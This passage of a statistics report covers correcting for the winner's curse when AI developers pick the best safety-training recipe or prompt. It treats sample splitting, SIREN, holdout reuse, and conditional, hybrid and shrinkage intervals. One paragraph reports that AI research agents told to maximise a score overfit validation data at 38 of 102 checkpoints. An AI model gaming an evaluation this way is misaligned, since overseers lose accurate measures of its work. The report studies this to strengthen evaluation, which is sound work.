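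The textbook form of sample splitting divides the prompts in half. Every recipe answers all 430 prompts, and the developer chooses a winner on one half and rescores it on the other. Berman and colleagues note two drawbacks, a wider interval and a less reliable choice, and both are large here. Most of this loss of precision and reliability is avoidable, because the second half includes 4,085 answers from recipes already rejected.

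When the developer screens all the recipes and then tests only the winner, the final test uses no answers on rejected recipes. Moving 1,000 answers from the screening to the final test lowers the winner's average true benefit by less than a tenth of a point, and it gives the developer an unbiased estimate that is more precise than the naive one. A larger final test has diminishing returns. If half of all the answers went to it, the winner would be tested on 4,300 fresh prompts and the standard error would fall to 0.6 points, but the screening would be as weak as it is under half and half.

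This arrangement needs 1,000 prompts that nobody has used, though. If experts have written only 430 suitable requests, prompts are scarcer than answers, and the choice is between splitting them and reusing them all with a correction. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation*, give a condition for which of these produces the narrower interval. Their intervals cover the whole distribution of a performance measure, such as response time, but the comparison also applies to a failure rate. To allow for the selection, their correction replaces the permitted error rate δ with a much smaller one, δ′. Reusing all the data gives the narrower interval only if the share of prompts held out for testing would have been below

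ln(2/δ) / ln(2/δ′)

With twenty candidates, one winner and δ = 5%, δ′ is about 0.01% and the threshold is 37%. So holding out half of the prompts gives a narrower interval than their correction, while holding out a quarter gives a wider one. Their correction has to work for shortlists of any size, but a correction for a single winner can use a larger δ′, which raises the threshold and makes reuse more attractive.

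### Cross-fitting and repeated splits

When the developer has to split the data, cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision. The developer chooses a recipe on the first half and scores it on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two held-out scores. If the twenty recipes are equally good, the standard error falls from 2.8 points to about 2.2. It doesn't fall to 2.0 because the two scores are slightly correlated.

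The drawback is that different recipes may win on the two halves, in which case the average describes neither. When one recipe is worth 8 points and the others nothing, the good one wins on both halves only 65% of the time. When all twenty are equally good, the same recipe wins on both halves 5% of the time. Cross-fitting estimates the average benefit of choosing a recipe with half the prompts. A developer who deploys the recipe that wins on all 430 will usually have a slightly better one than the estimate suggests. In the case where the recipes vary, the average estimate is 4.9 points and the deployed recipe is worth 5.4.

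This fits what Berman and colleagues found in simulations with two treatments. Cross-fitting left the least bias in the winner's estimated value when the treatments were equal or close in value, but the uncorrected estimate did best when their values were far apart. The uncorrected scores were best throughout for choosing a treatment, because they use all the data. A developer can therefore choose on all the prompts and use cross-fitting only for the reported number, which will be a little low.

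A single split also adds random error, since another random division could give a different result. Averaging over many splits removes most of this error, but the splits all reuse the same prompts, so the average can't be more informative than those prompts allow. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues with 500 test questions and ten candidates, going from one split to five shortened the interval by 22%, and going from five to ten shortened it by another 4%. Because the splits share prompts, the developer can't treat ten of them as ten independent experiments. The interval has to reflect how much the result would change with new prompts, but the variation between splits only measures how much it depends on the division.

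### SIREN step by step

SIREN, the method from Zhang and colleagues, combines repeated splitting with an interval meant to account for this dependence. They designed it for prompt tuning, where a program searches for instructions that raise a model's score, and first released it in May 2026.

1. The search finishes, and the developer freezes a shortlist of candidates. The shortlist then goes to a separate pool of questions that the search never used.
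2. The method divides the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. It averages each candidate's scores on the scoring half and turns the averages into weights with a softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to e^(score/τ). The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the leader. A very low temperature puts almost all the weight on it, and a high one makes the weights nearly equal.
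4. It applies the weights to the candidates' scores on the held-out half, giving one weighted average.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, usually ten times, and averages the results.
6. It builds the interval with a bootstrap, a way of estimating uncertainty by simulating repetitions from the data already collected. Each question can affect the estimate through the held-out scores or through the weights. The method adds up both effects for each question, multiplies each total by a random number, and repeats this 2,000 times to see how much the estimate varies.

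The softmax replaces the obvious rule of giving all the weight to the top scorer. Under that rule, a small change in the questions can switch the winner when two candidates are close, and the bootstrap doesn't capture the resulting jump. In simulations with two candidates, coverage of the 95% intervals fell as low as 89.8% under that rule but stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% under softmax. Coverage was worst when the gap between the candidates was small enough that the winner often changed but large enough that the change mattered, rather than at exact ties, where both candidates are equally good.

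In another simulation, without splitting, equally good candidates all answered the same 500 questions. With one candidate, the usual 95% interval had 95.7% coverage. With fifty, the winner's score was 4.3 points too high on average, and coverage was 49.3%. Coverage was higher than the 28% in the earlier table because the candidates shared the questions and therefore some of their errors. Whenever the interval missed, it was too high. Its standard error was 1.58 times the real spread of the winner's score, so the interval was wider than necessary, but it was centred too high. SIREN's intervals contained their target about 94% to 95% of the time.

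Splitting also matters when comparing two teams. Zhang and colleagues simulated two equally good systems, one with fifty candidates to choose from and the other with three. When they compared the best scores, the system with fifty candidates appeared better 94% of the time.

### What SIREN estimates

The main test on real models used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Combining the two subjects with eleven open-weight models, two prompt tuners (random search and DSPy) and four search budgets gave 176 cases. On average, the naive winner's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, depending on the subject and tuner. Using that score to decide whether tuning had beaten the default prompt gave the wrong answer in 67 of the 176 cases, counting exact ties as wrong, while SIREN gave the wrong answer in 9.

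Most of the gap in the random-search runs comes from the softmax weighting rather than a winner's curse. The study set the softmax temperature to 1, and its scores lie between 0 and 1. At that temperature, candidates scoring 0.30 and 0.40 get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. SIREN's target is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, whereas a developer would normally deploy the top scorer. The reference value is also close to that average, because it comes from applying the softmax rule to 100,000 random splits of the same scores. SIREN's closeness to the reference value mainly shows that ten splits give nearly the same answer as 100,000.

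For example, on mathematics with random search at the smallest budget, the best prompt for Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.4%, almost the same as the default's 32.5%. The reference and SIREN's estimate were both 21.3%. Luck can't explain an 11-point gap, because with 1,251 questions the standard error is about 1.3 points, and the best of ten equally good prompts would score about 2 points too high. The paper's comparison method, which picks the top scorer in each of ten splits and averages the held-out scores, gave 32.3%. So the winning prompt was about as good as it looked, and the rest of the shortlist was much worse.

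The same comparison method gives a rough measure of luck in the whole study. Its average was 0.7 to 0.9 points below the naive score in each combination of subject and tuner. This difference probably overestimates luck slightly, because choosing on half the questions also picks somewhat worse prompts. For random search, subtracting it leaves about 2.2 points of the 3.1-point gap on mathematics, and 1.2 of the 1.9-point gap on law, attributable to the difference between the top scorer and the weighted average. For DSPy on law, however, luck could account for nearly all of the 1.0-point gap.

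In appendices to the revised paper, Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target, so the naive score was no longer judged against a weighted average. The average error was then 0.22 points for the naive score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both gave the right direction in 165 of the 176 cases. This confirms that much of the original gap came from comparing different quantities. It doesn't show that the naive score is safe, though, because the new targets treat the observed score table as the whole population of questions, so a prompt that was lucky on those questions counts as truly good.

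They also ran the search again on new data, for one model on the law questions. With five development samples and two random seeds for each, the tuner's chosen prompts averaged 35.2% on separate questions, and the softmax-weighted shortlists averaged 34.4%. They then compared the weighted shortlist from one search fixed in advance with the average chosen prompt over repeated searches. The difference was −0.47 points, with an interval from −2.98 to 1.89, too wide to show equivalence within their preset 1-point margin. They also used nested cross-validation, which reruns the whole search with a different fifth of the questions held out each time. Across twenty complete searches, the chosen prompts averaged 32.4% on the held-out questions, and SIREN's estimate was 32.7%. These results are reassuring for that model and subject, but they don't settle cases like Qwen2.5-7B, where the shortlist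 varies a lot in quality.

The problem would be severe in the running example. If one recipe is worth 8 points and nineteen are worth nothing, a softmax at temperature 1 gives the good recipe a weight of 5.4%, barely more than the 5% it would get under equal weighting. Even with noise-free scores, the weighted benefit would be only 0.4 points. It would be 0.8 points at a temperature of 0.1, which the simulations used, and nearly 8 at 0.01. But as the temperature falls, the softmax approaches the top-scorer rule, whose intervals were unreliable near ties.

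SIREN is suitable if a developer plans to deploy a weighted mixture or wants to know the typical quality of a shortlist. For a single deployed winner, a separate fresh test is simpler and measures that winner's benefit. Anyone who reports a SIREN estimate should also give the temperature and the winner's weight.

### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set is fresh only until its results influence a choice. Suppose the developer requires a 95% lower bound above 4.5 points. The winner fails the fresh test, so the developer builds another recipe and tests it on the same 1,000 prompts. A recipe whose true benefit is exactly 4.5 points has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer tries ten such recipes with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The tenth test may look fresh in the report, but by then the developer has used the set to choose among recipes.

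Using new prompts every time avoids this at a high price. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives formulas for the cost. To measure T models to within ε of their true scores, with a total chance of error δ, a developer who has fixed all the models in advance needs

ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

prompts. For twenty models, a margin of 5 points and δ = 5%, that is about 1,340. If each model depends on the results of earlier ones, this guarantee no longer holds. A new test set at every step restores it but takes T times as many prompts, or about 26,700.

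Adaptive data analysis is the study of analyses that depend on earlier results from the same data. Researchers in this field try to make a held-out set safe to reuse by limiting how much each answer reveals about it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduced a "reusable holdout" based on differential privacy, a technique that adds noise so that no single data point has much influence. An algorithm compares a model's scores on the training data and the held-out set. The analyst sees only the training score unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case the analyst sees a noisy version of the held-out score. The algorithm can give only a limited number of these noisy scores.

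The method can therefore handle very many questions as long as few of them expose a disagreement. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) argues that this seriously limits analysts who explore freely. An arbitrary search may produce many "bad" hypotheses, and the number the method can handle grows only with the square of the held-out set's size. A safety team that trains recipes on one collection of harmful requests and tests them on another could easily run into this limit, because recipes often do better on the requests they were trained on.

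A stricter approach is to reveal only one yes-or-no answer per test. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let AI research agents submit models one after another and told them only whether each had beaten the best so far. There are a limited number of possible answer sequences, and each leads to one particular model, so an interval wide enough to hold for all those models at once also holds for the one finally selected. With 5,000 test items and up to 50 submissions, the interval extended 2.4 points on either side for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. With 1,000 items, the same formula gives 5.3 and 10.5 points. A sharper version can reduce the width by up to about half, but even that is wide compared with the 2.6 points from a single test of one recipe on 1,000 unused prompts.

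In practice, reuse often does less harm than these worst-case formulas allow. Bertran and colleagues cite studies in which gains on heavily reused benchmarks largely carried over to new test sets. They argue that this happens because successful methods are simple enough to describe briefly, so they can't contain much detail about particular test items. They had fresh agents rebuild models in eight tasks from descriptions of 32 tokens (words or parts of words), without access to the validation data, and the rebuilt models largely matched the originals. One-bit feedback also worked at least as well as full scores for finding good models.

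But agents did overfit when they were given access to the validation data and told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on a separate held-out set. Those gains disappeared when new agents tried to reproduce them from short descriptions. None of the eight tasks measured refusals, so the reassuring results may not carry over to safety training. A developer who lets agents search for interventions should keep the test prompts out of the agents' workspace, give them only as much feedback as the search needs, and reserve a set that nobody queries until the final choice.

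### Problems that new prompts leave in place

Sometimes a held-out set isn't independent of the selection data even the first time it is used. Suppose a random split of the earlier test set, with 43 requests in ten phrasings each, puts five phrasings of every request in each half. A recipe's average errors in the two halves then have a correlation of about 0.68, so roughly two-thirds of the winner's luck on the selection half reappears in the held-out score. To prevent this, the developer should keep all phrasings of a request in the same half. All prompts that use the same attack template should also stay together if the claim is about templates that the test doesn't include.

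A fresh test also can't remove the luck that came from training. In the earlier case of twenty recipes trained once each, retesting on new prompts would remove only about half of the winning checkpoint's 5.3-point excess over its recipe's average. A judge that misses the winner's failures will usually miss them on new prompts too.

Finally, the developer has to run the winner on the new prompts, not predict its result. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a fitted model estimates the gain from a new policy. The estimated improvement can exceed the real one by any amount, even though the historical data come from random assignment, the fitted model is accurate and has the right form, and the evaluation uses sample splitting. Developers face a similar risk if they save money by using a statistical model to predict how a recipe would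 score on prompts it never answered.

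## Correcting the interval without fresh data

A fresh test isn't always possible, because the developer may have no unused prompts left, or a reader may have only the scores in a published report. Splitting the existing prompts between choosing and testing avoids the need for new ones, but it leads to worse choices. In simulations based on the JOBSTART results, Andrews and colleagues found that the true effect of the chosen site was $514 lower on average, a drop of more than a quarter, when the site was chosen using half the data instead of all of it.

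The alternative is to choose the intervention using all the data and then build an interval that accounts for that choice. Andrews and colleagues compare simultaneous, conditional and hybrid intervals. All three use only the candidates' scores, their standard errors and the correlations between their errors.

In the formulas below, x is the winner's measured benefit, μ is its true benefit, σ is its standard error and r is the runner-up's measured benefit. In the running example, x is 8 points and σ is 2. The correction depends heavily on r, so we work the example with r at 7 and again at 3. An r of 7 is typical when all twenty recipes are equally good, since their top two scores then differ by 0.9 points on average. An r of 3 fits the case where one recipe has a true benefit of 8 points and the other nineteen have none, since the best of those nineteen then scores 3.7 on average.

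### The simultaneous interval

The simultaneous interval has a margin wide enough to hold for all the candidates at once. Let c be the value that the largest of the K errors, measured in standard errors, stays below 95% of the time. The lower bound is then

x − cσ

If every candidate's error is below c standard errors, so is the winner's, whichever candidate wins. For 95% coverage with twenty independent errors, c solves Φ(c)^20 = 0.95, which gives 2.80 and a lower bound of 2.4 points. A two-sided interval bases c on the largest error in either direction. Andrews and colleagues call this the projection interval and give two-sided values of c of about 2.24 for two candidates, 2.8 for ten and 3.28 for fifty.

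A developer who doesn't know the correlations can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% allowance for error equally among the candidates. Each of the twenty gets 0.25%, so c is 2.81, and the bound is almost the same.

The simultaneous bound has exactly 95% coverage when the twenty recipes are equally good. If one recipe is so far ahead that it always wins, only its own error matters, and coverage is 99.7%. The bound is then more conservative than necessary, because it corrects for nineteen recipes that would never have been selected.

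### The conditional interval

The conditional interval uses the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up. Suppose we look only at repetitions in which this recipe wins and its rivals get the scores they actually got. The winner's score is then always above r, so it follows a normal distribution with everything below r cut off, known as a truncated normal distribution. If the true benefit is μ, the probability of a score of x or more is

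P(μ) = [1 − Φ((x − μ)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((r − μ)/σ)]

The numerator is the ordinary probability of scoring at least x, and the denominator is the probability of beating the runner-up. P(μ) rises with μ, and the 95% lower bound is the value of μ at which P(μ) equals 5%. With the runner-up at 3, the lower bound is 4.46 points. A recipe with that true benefit would score 8 or more 3.8% of the time and beat 3 points 76.7% of the time, and 3.8% divided by 76.7% is about 5%. A two-sided 95% interval runs from the μ at which P(μ) is 2.5% to the μ at which it is 97.5%.

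When the errors are independent, this calculation doesn't use the number of candidates. If the developer had tried 60 recipes instead of 20, the simultaneous bound would fall from 2.4 points to 1.7, but the conditional bound would not change if the runner-up were the same. Omitting a forgotten experiment that scored below the runner-up therefore doesn't affect the conditional bound.

### The median-unbiased estimate

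The same formula gives a corrected estimate of the benefit, the value of μ at which P(μ) is 50%. This estimate is median-unbiased, meaning it is too high half the time and too low half the time, for each possible winner separately. With the runner-up at 7, the corrected estimate is 5.9 points, 2.1 points below the measured benefit. With the runner-up at 3, it is 8.0, and the correction is negligible.

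A median-unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. If the runner-up had scored 7.9, the estimate would be about −20 points, meaning that the recipe raised the failure rate from 30% to 50%. The estimate also doesn't use the other eighteen scores, although they may be good evidence about whether the recipes are all roughly equal.

### The hybrid interval

The hybrid interval repeats the conditional calculation but limits how low the answer can go. Andrews and colleagues define it for two-sided intervals, and this report uses the one-sided equivalent.

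1. The developer sets aside a small part β of the permitted error rate α. Andrews and colleagues suggest a tenth of it, so β is 0.5% when α is 5%.
2. The developer computes a simultaneous lower bound with confidence 1 − β. For twenty independent candidates, its multiplier c_β is 3.48, so the bound is 8 − 3.48 × 2, or 1.0 points.
3. The developer repeats the conditional calculation on the assumption that the true benefit is above this limit. On that assumption, the winner's score can't exceed μ + c_βσ, so the normal distribution is now cut off at both ends. The hybrid lower bound is the μ that solves

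[Φ(c_β) − Φ((x − μ)/σ)] / [Φ(c_β) − Φ((r − μ)/σ)] = (α − β)/(1 − β)

The right-hand side is 4.5% instead of 5% because the assumption in the third step can be wrong 0.5% of the time. The hybrid bound therefore has at least 95% unconditional coverage, but it doesn't guarantee 95% for each possible winner. The same calculation with 50% on the right-hand side gives a hybrid estimate. In the two-sided version, the estimate's chance of being too high differs from 50% by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

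A larger β raises the limit but lowers the bound when the winner is far ahead. At the default β of 0.5%, the limit is 1.0 points and the bound for a clear winner is 4.6, compared with the naive bound of 4.7. With β at 1%, the limit would rise to 1.4 and the bound for a clear winner would fall to 4.5. The developer has to fix β before seeing the scores.

### A close runner-up and a distant one

| 95% lower bound on the winner's benefit, in points | Runner-up at 7 | Runner-up at 3 |
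|---|---|---|
| Naive | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Simultaneous | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Conditional | −4.2 | 4.5 |
| Hybrid | 1.2 | 4.4 |

The simultaneous bound is the highest corrected bound when the runner-up's score is close to the winner's, and the conditional bound is the highest when it isn't. The hybrid bound comes second in both cases. The order switches at a runner-up score of about 5.7 points, where all three corrected bounds are nearly equal. If the safety argument requires a benefit of at least 4.5 points, as in the earlier example, only the naive bound is high enough, though the conditional bound is just short at 4.46.

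The conditional bound drops sharply when the winner only narrowly beats the runner-up. A recipe with a true benefit far below 7 points needs a very large error to beat a runner-up measured at 7, and errors large enough to do so rarely exceed the required size by much. When such a recipe does win, it usually wins narrowly, so a narrow win is weak evidence against even a very low true benefit.

The lower bound falls quickly as the winner's lead shrinks. If μ is far below r, the lead over the runner-up is roughly exponentially distributed with a mean of σ²/(r − μ). This puts the lower bound about 3σ²/(x − r) below the two leading scores, so halving the lead roughly doubles the distance. The bound is 12 points below the winner's score when the runner-up is at 7, and 24 points below, at −16, when the runner-up is at 7.5. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024)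 cites a proof that the average length of these intervals is infinite, which is why Andrews and colleagues compare median lengths instead.

Such an interval still has its nominal coverage, but it is useless for a safety argument. Most release decisions probably don't need conditional coverage anyway.

Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid interval as the default. In their JOBSTART simulations, it had a shorter median length than the simultaneous interval at every setting they tried. But length is a slightly misleading measure when only the lower end matters. With the runner-up at 7, the two-sided hybrid interval runs from 0.7 to 11.7 points and the simultaneous one from 2.0 to 14.0. The hybrid interval is shorter because its upper end is lower, which does not help someone who has to show a minimum benefit.

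The developer also has to choose the construction before seeing the scores. Computing two 95% bounds and reporting the higher one is another form of selection, and the reported bound could be too high as much as 10% of the time.

### When the candidates share some of their error

The figures so far assume independent errors, but developers usually run every recipe on the same prompts. Shared error makes all three corrections less severe, and it helps the conditional bound most.

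Suppose that any two recipes' errors have a correlation ρ and that all the standard errors are equal. If the winner's error had been a point lower, the runner-up's would have been ρ points lower on average, so the winner could have lost more than its lead and still come first. The cut-off in the conditional formula therefore changes from r to

(r − ρx)/(1 − ρ)

With the runner-up at 7 and a correlation of 0.5, the cut-off is 6 points instead of 7. The conditional bound rises from −4.2 points to 1.6, the median-unbiased estimate from 5.9 to 7.4, and the hybrid bound from 1.2 to 2.0. The simultaneous bound rises only from 2.4 to 2.7. Andrews and colleagues also give the general formula for unequal standard errors and correlations. Each rival then has its own cut-off, and the highest cut-off usually applies, which may not come from the highest-scoring rival.

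A reader who has only the published scores can't estimate these correlations, so the Bonferroni version of the simultaneous bound is the safe choice.

### Job-training sites and neighbourhoods

In JOBSTART, San Jose's estimated effect was $6,547 and the runner-up's was $2,093, a lead of about three of San Jose's standard errors. The intervals follow the pattern of the example with a distant runner-up:

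| Method | 95% interval for the San Jose effect |
|---|---|
| Naive | $3,615 to $9,479 |
| Conditional | $3,485 to $9,478 |
| Hybrid | $3,420 to $9,538 |
| Simultaneous | $2,232 to $10,862 |

The simultaneous interval is 47% longer than the naive one, and relying on it would have made the comparison with the later trial less clear. It overlaps the ordinary interval for the four new sites that reproduced the programme faithfully, but not the ordinary interval for all twelve new sites.

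Andrews and colleagues also turned their corrections into forecasts by accounting for the noise in the follow-up study. Assuming the two trials differed only by chance, the hybrid forecast for the average of the twelve new sites was $2,531 to $10,529. The actual result was a loss of $1,135. AI developers could use the same method after release. If a later evaluation falls outside the forecast range, the winner's curse alone is unlikely to explain it, and the developer should look for a change in the prompts, the judge or the model.

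Their other application is much closer to a tie. An experiment in Seattle encouraged families with housing vouchers to move to neighbourhoods where children from poor families had gone on to earn more. Andrews and colleagues imitated this selection by choosing the top third of neighbourhoods by estimate in each of the 50 largest US commuting zones. They then estimated how many percentile points higher a child's expected adult income rank was, on average, in those neighbourhoods than in the places where voucher families already lived.

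The uncorrected estimate of the advantage averaged 12.25 points across the zones, the hybrid estimate 10.27 and the conditional estimate 8.19. The hybrid intervals were above zero in all 50 zones, but the conditional intervals included zero in 22. The uncorrected intervals were about 1.1 points wide on average. The 2023 manuscript gives two different average widths for each of the other methods, 3.3 and 3.6 points for the hybrid intervals and 19 and 21 points for the conditional ones.

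The conditional intervals are so long because there are so many ways to choose a third of a city's neighbourhoods. Swapping a neighbourhood that barely made the selection for one that barely missed it hardly changes the average, so the best selection always has a very close runner-up. A developer who chose the best five of fifteen output filters to run together would have the same problem, because many of the 3,003 possible combinations would score nearly the same.

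### What the methods assume

The conditional and hybrid intervals require a known selection rule, and the standard formulas assume that the developer chose the intervention with the highest score. They still apply when the score is a weighted index of several measures or a benefit divided by its standard error, and when the developer selects on one measure and reports another. They also allow for a minimum requirement for adoption, which can be treated as another candidate with a fixed score. If the developer would have kept the unchanged model unless the measured benefit exceeded 5 points, the cut-off is at least 5. With the runner-up at 3, this requirement lowers the conditional bound from 4.5 points to 3.4.

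Some common selection rules don't fit, though, and conditional methods for them have to be worked out case by case. For example, a safety team may choose the recipe with the lowest rate of harmful answers among those whose rate of needless refusals stays under a limit. Andrews and colleagues give a similar example, picking the site with the largest effect on earnings among those that don't reduce school completion. The simultaneous interval needs no change, because it holds for every candidate on the list and so for any way of choosing among them, including an unrecorded judgement call.

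All three constructions, as set out here, assume that the errors are roughly normal and that their variances and correlations are well estimated. The theory behind them also assumes that the number of candidates stays fixed as the number of prompts grows, and that no errors are almost perfectly correlated. Twenty different recipes and 430 prompts probably meet these conditions, but hundreds of checkpoints from a few training runs may not.

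Correcting for selection doesn't fix a wrong standard error. If the 430 prompts were 43 requests, each phrased ten ways, the standard error would be 3.8 points, as calculated earlier, and the simultaneous bound would be −2.6 points instead of 2.4.

The normal approximation matters more here than in an ordinary interval, because the corrections use the far tails of the distribution. The hybrid limit depends on an error that a single recipe exceeds about once in 4,000 tests. For the simultaneous bound, the developer can avoid the approximation by combining the exact binomial method with the Bonferroni correction. The winner failed 95 of 430 prompts, and an exact bound with a 0.25% chance of error puts its true failure rate at no more than 28.2%, so the benefit is at least 1.8 points. The normal approximation gives 2.4 points, mainly because its standard error of 2 points is too small for a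 recipe that really fails 28% of the time.

### When the search is adaptive

In an adaptive search, earlier scores help determine which recipes the developer tests next. The conditional and hybrid formulas don't apply to such a search, because they assume that the rival recipes' true benefits are fixed and that a recipe wins by scoring above a cut-off. Andrews and colleagues leave extending their methods to adaptive experiments for future work.

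The simultaneous interval remains valid under some kinds of adaptive search. Suppose the developer has set a maximum of twenty recipes and tests each one on a fresh set of prompts. A recipe's error on unseen prompts is below c standard errors with probability Φ(c), regardless of how the developer designed the recipe. The chance that all twenty errors are below c standard errors is therefore still Φ(c)^20, and the bound of 2.4 points holds.

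The evidence for a benefit can also hold up when the developer reuses the prompts, if they can list every recipe the search could have tried. For example, an automated search might test 20 recipes from a grid of 200, using earlier scores to decide which to test next. The interval then has to allow for all 200, because different scores would have led the search to other parts of the grid. This correction reduces the lower bound to about 1 point, which is still above zero.

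But if a researcher or an AI agent can write any recipe after studying failures on the same prompts, nobody can make such a list. Allowing for only the twenty recipes tried isn't enough, since the search may have fitted each one to the peculiarities of those prompts. None of the three constructions is reliable in that case, so the developer needs a fresh test.

### Several winners and other extensions

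A developer may adopt the best three filters together, or publish every recipe that clears a significance threshold. The simultaneous interval works unchanged in both cases, because its margin holds for all candidates at once. The conditional and hybrid intervals are much harder to extend. Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh (2024), in *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Economic Mobility*, show that the calculation then involves a truncated normal distribution in several dimensions, which makes it too slow for many uses.

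They instead propose a two-step method that first puts confidence limits on the differences between the candidates' true values. It then simulates new errors many times, counting a candidate's error only if those limits allow that candidate to be among the winners. The margin comes from the largest error counted in each simulation, so candidates with no real chance of winning add little to it. In their simulations, the intervals were up to 27% shorter than simultaneous ones.

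Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh applied this to JOBSTART, supposing that officials had selected every site with a significant effect at the 5% level. The interval for San Jose was then $2,476 to $10,618, which still excludes zero. For most of the selected Seattle neighbourhoods, however, they could not rule out that moving there brought no gain. This is consistent with the clear average gain that Andrews and colleagues found, because it is easier to show that a group is better on average than to show that each member is. There can likewise be clear evidence that a shortlist of recipes helps on average, but not that each recipe does.

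Selection also distorts the scores of losing candidates, and low-ranked ones tend to look worse than they are. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) provides corrected estimates for ranked lists, which a team could use to revisit its rejected recipes.

For longer shortlists, Farzaneh and Simeone control the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value. Their method measures evidence with e-values. When the hypothesis under test is true, an e-value averages at most 1, so it reaches 20 or more at most 5% of the time. Like the simultaneous interval, the method works for any way of choosing from a fixed list. They tested it on 43 ways of generating database queries with one language model, keeping the 30 with the best average scores. The level of performance it could guarantee was higher than with sample splitting.

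With the family of e-values they mainly use, tuned to the size of the shortlist, the method gives a narrower interval than the Bonferroni correction only if the developer keeps more than

e × ln(K/δ)

of the K candidates, where e is about 2.72 and δ is the permitted error rate. For 43 candidates and the 10% error rate they used, the threshold is between 16 and 17, so the method suited a shortlist of 30. For twenty candidates and a 5% error rate it is also just over 16, so a developer who keeps only one recipe is better off with Bonferroni.

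Zrnic and Fithian's method, the zoom correction, is a simultaneous interval that corrects less for candidates far behind the leader. It works even when the correlations are unknown, and it approaches the naive interval when every rival is far behind. They tried it on win rates from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between models' answers. It narrowed the set of models that might be the best from nine to six.

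But the zoom correction improves on Bonferroni at the lower end of the interval only if some candidate trails the winner by more than four times the Bonferroni margin. In the running example, this is about 24 points, so a recipe would have to raise the failure rate from 30% to more than 46%. The method is therefore more useful for a wide-ranging search with many very bad candidates than for twenty variations on a sensible recipe.

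Zrnic and Fithian find that the hybrid interval is usually the shortest when the errors are close to normal and their correlations are known. However, its simultaneous limit allows for every candidate, including those with little chance of being selected, which can make the interval wider than necessary. They suggest computing that limit with the zoom correction instead, an idea they credit to Isaiah Andrews, and expect the combination to do better than the standard hybrid.

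## Shrinking the estimate, resampling, and choosing a correction

The simultaneous, conditional and hybrid intervals use only the scores from the comparison. A developer often also knows how much similar interventions have helped before. If most of them lowered the failure rate by about 2 points, a measured benefit of 8 points is probably partly luck. Shrinkage adjusts for this by pulling the measured benefit towards the average benefit of comparable interventions.

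### The shrinkage formula

Suppose the true benefits of comparable recipes are normally distributed with average m and standard deviation τ. Statisticians call this background distribution the prior. If a recipe has a measured benefit of x with standard error σ, the best estimate of its true benefit is

wx + (1 − w)m, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The weight w is the share of the variation in measured benefits that comes from real differences between recipes. In the running example, suppose m and τ are both 2 points. Since σ is also 2, w is one half and the estimate falls from 8 points to 5. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of σ√w, or 1.4 points, so the 95% lower bound is 5 − 1.645 × 1.4, or 2.7.

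Shrinkage can also change which recipe looks best if some were tested less than others. With the same prior, a recipe that scores 8 with a standard error of 4 has an estimated benefit of 3.2 points, while one that scores 7 with a standard error of 1.5 has an estimated benefit of 5.2.

### Why a correct prior already allows for selection

The formula doesn't use the number of candidates or the fact that this recipe won, and it doesn't need to. Among a huge number of recipes drawn from the prior and scored with a standard error of 2, those that score 8 have an average true benefit of 5. Whether one of them won its comparison depended on its rivals' scores, which give no information about the recipe itself if the recipes and their errors are independent.

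*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) shows algebraically that selecting on the score multiplies the probability of every true benefit that could have produced that score by the same factor, so the factor cancels. In the earlier case where the recipes' benefits averaged 2.75 points, the winner's score averaged 8.0 and its true benefit averaged 5.4, which matches the formula.

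Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, tested the idea on 100,000 simulated effects and kept the 932 with the most significant results. Intervals based on the correct prior contained the true value for 95.3% of the selected effects. The usual 95% intervals contained it for 95.1% of all the effects but only 65.4% of the selected ones.

The argument fails if the developer selects among repeated measurements of the same recipe. Suppose they keep evaluating one recipe on new prompts until it scores at least 7 points, then report only the last score, which is 8. Any recipe would pass eventually, so passing is hardly evidence of quality. With the same prior, the correct estimate is about 2.3 points instead of 5. A developer who used the results of every run would not need this adjustment.

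It also fails if the recipes are related and the developer uses only the winner's score. Twenty recipes built on the same data may all be fairly good or all fairly poor, and the losers' scores help to show which. Lu and Deng (2016) derived the resulting error in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*. In one of their examples, ten treatments share half the variance of their true effects, and the measurement noise is twice the spread of those effects. A winner that scores 3.25 times that spread should get an estimate of 0.40 times the spread, but its score alone gives 0.65. If the measurement errors are more strongly correlated than the true effects, the winner's score alone gives too low an estimate. Conditioning on all the scores removes the bias in both cases.

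### When the prior is wrong

The result depends heavily on the prior. The table applies different priors to the same measured benefit of 8 points.

| Assumed average benefit | Assumed spread | Estimate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| 0 | 2 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

The last row shows what a developer might get by taking the prior from published interventions. Those are mostly winners with inflated scores, so the prior would reintroduce the winner's curse. A better source is a record of everything the team has tried on similar models, including the failures.

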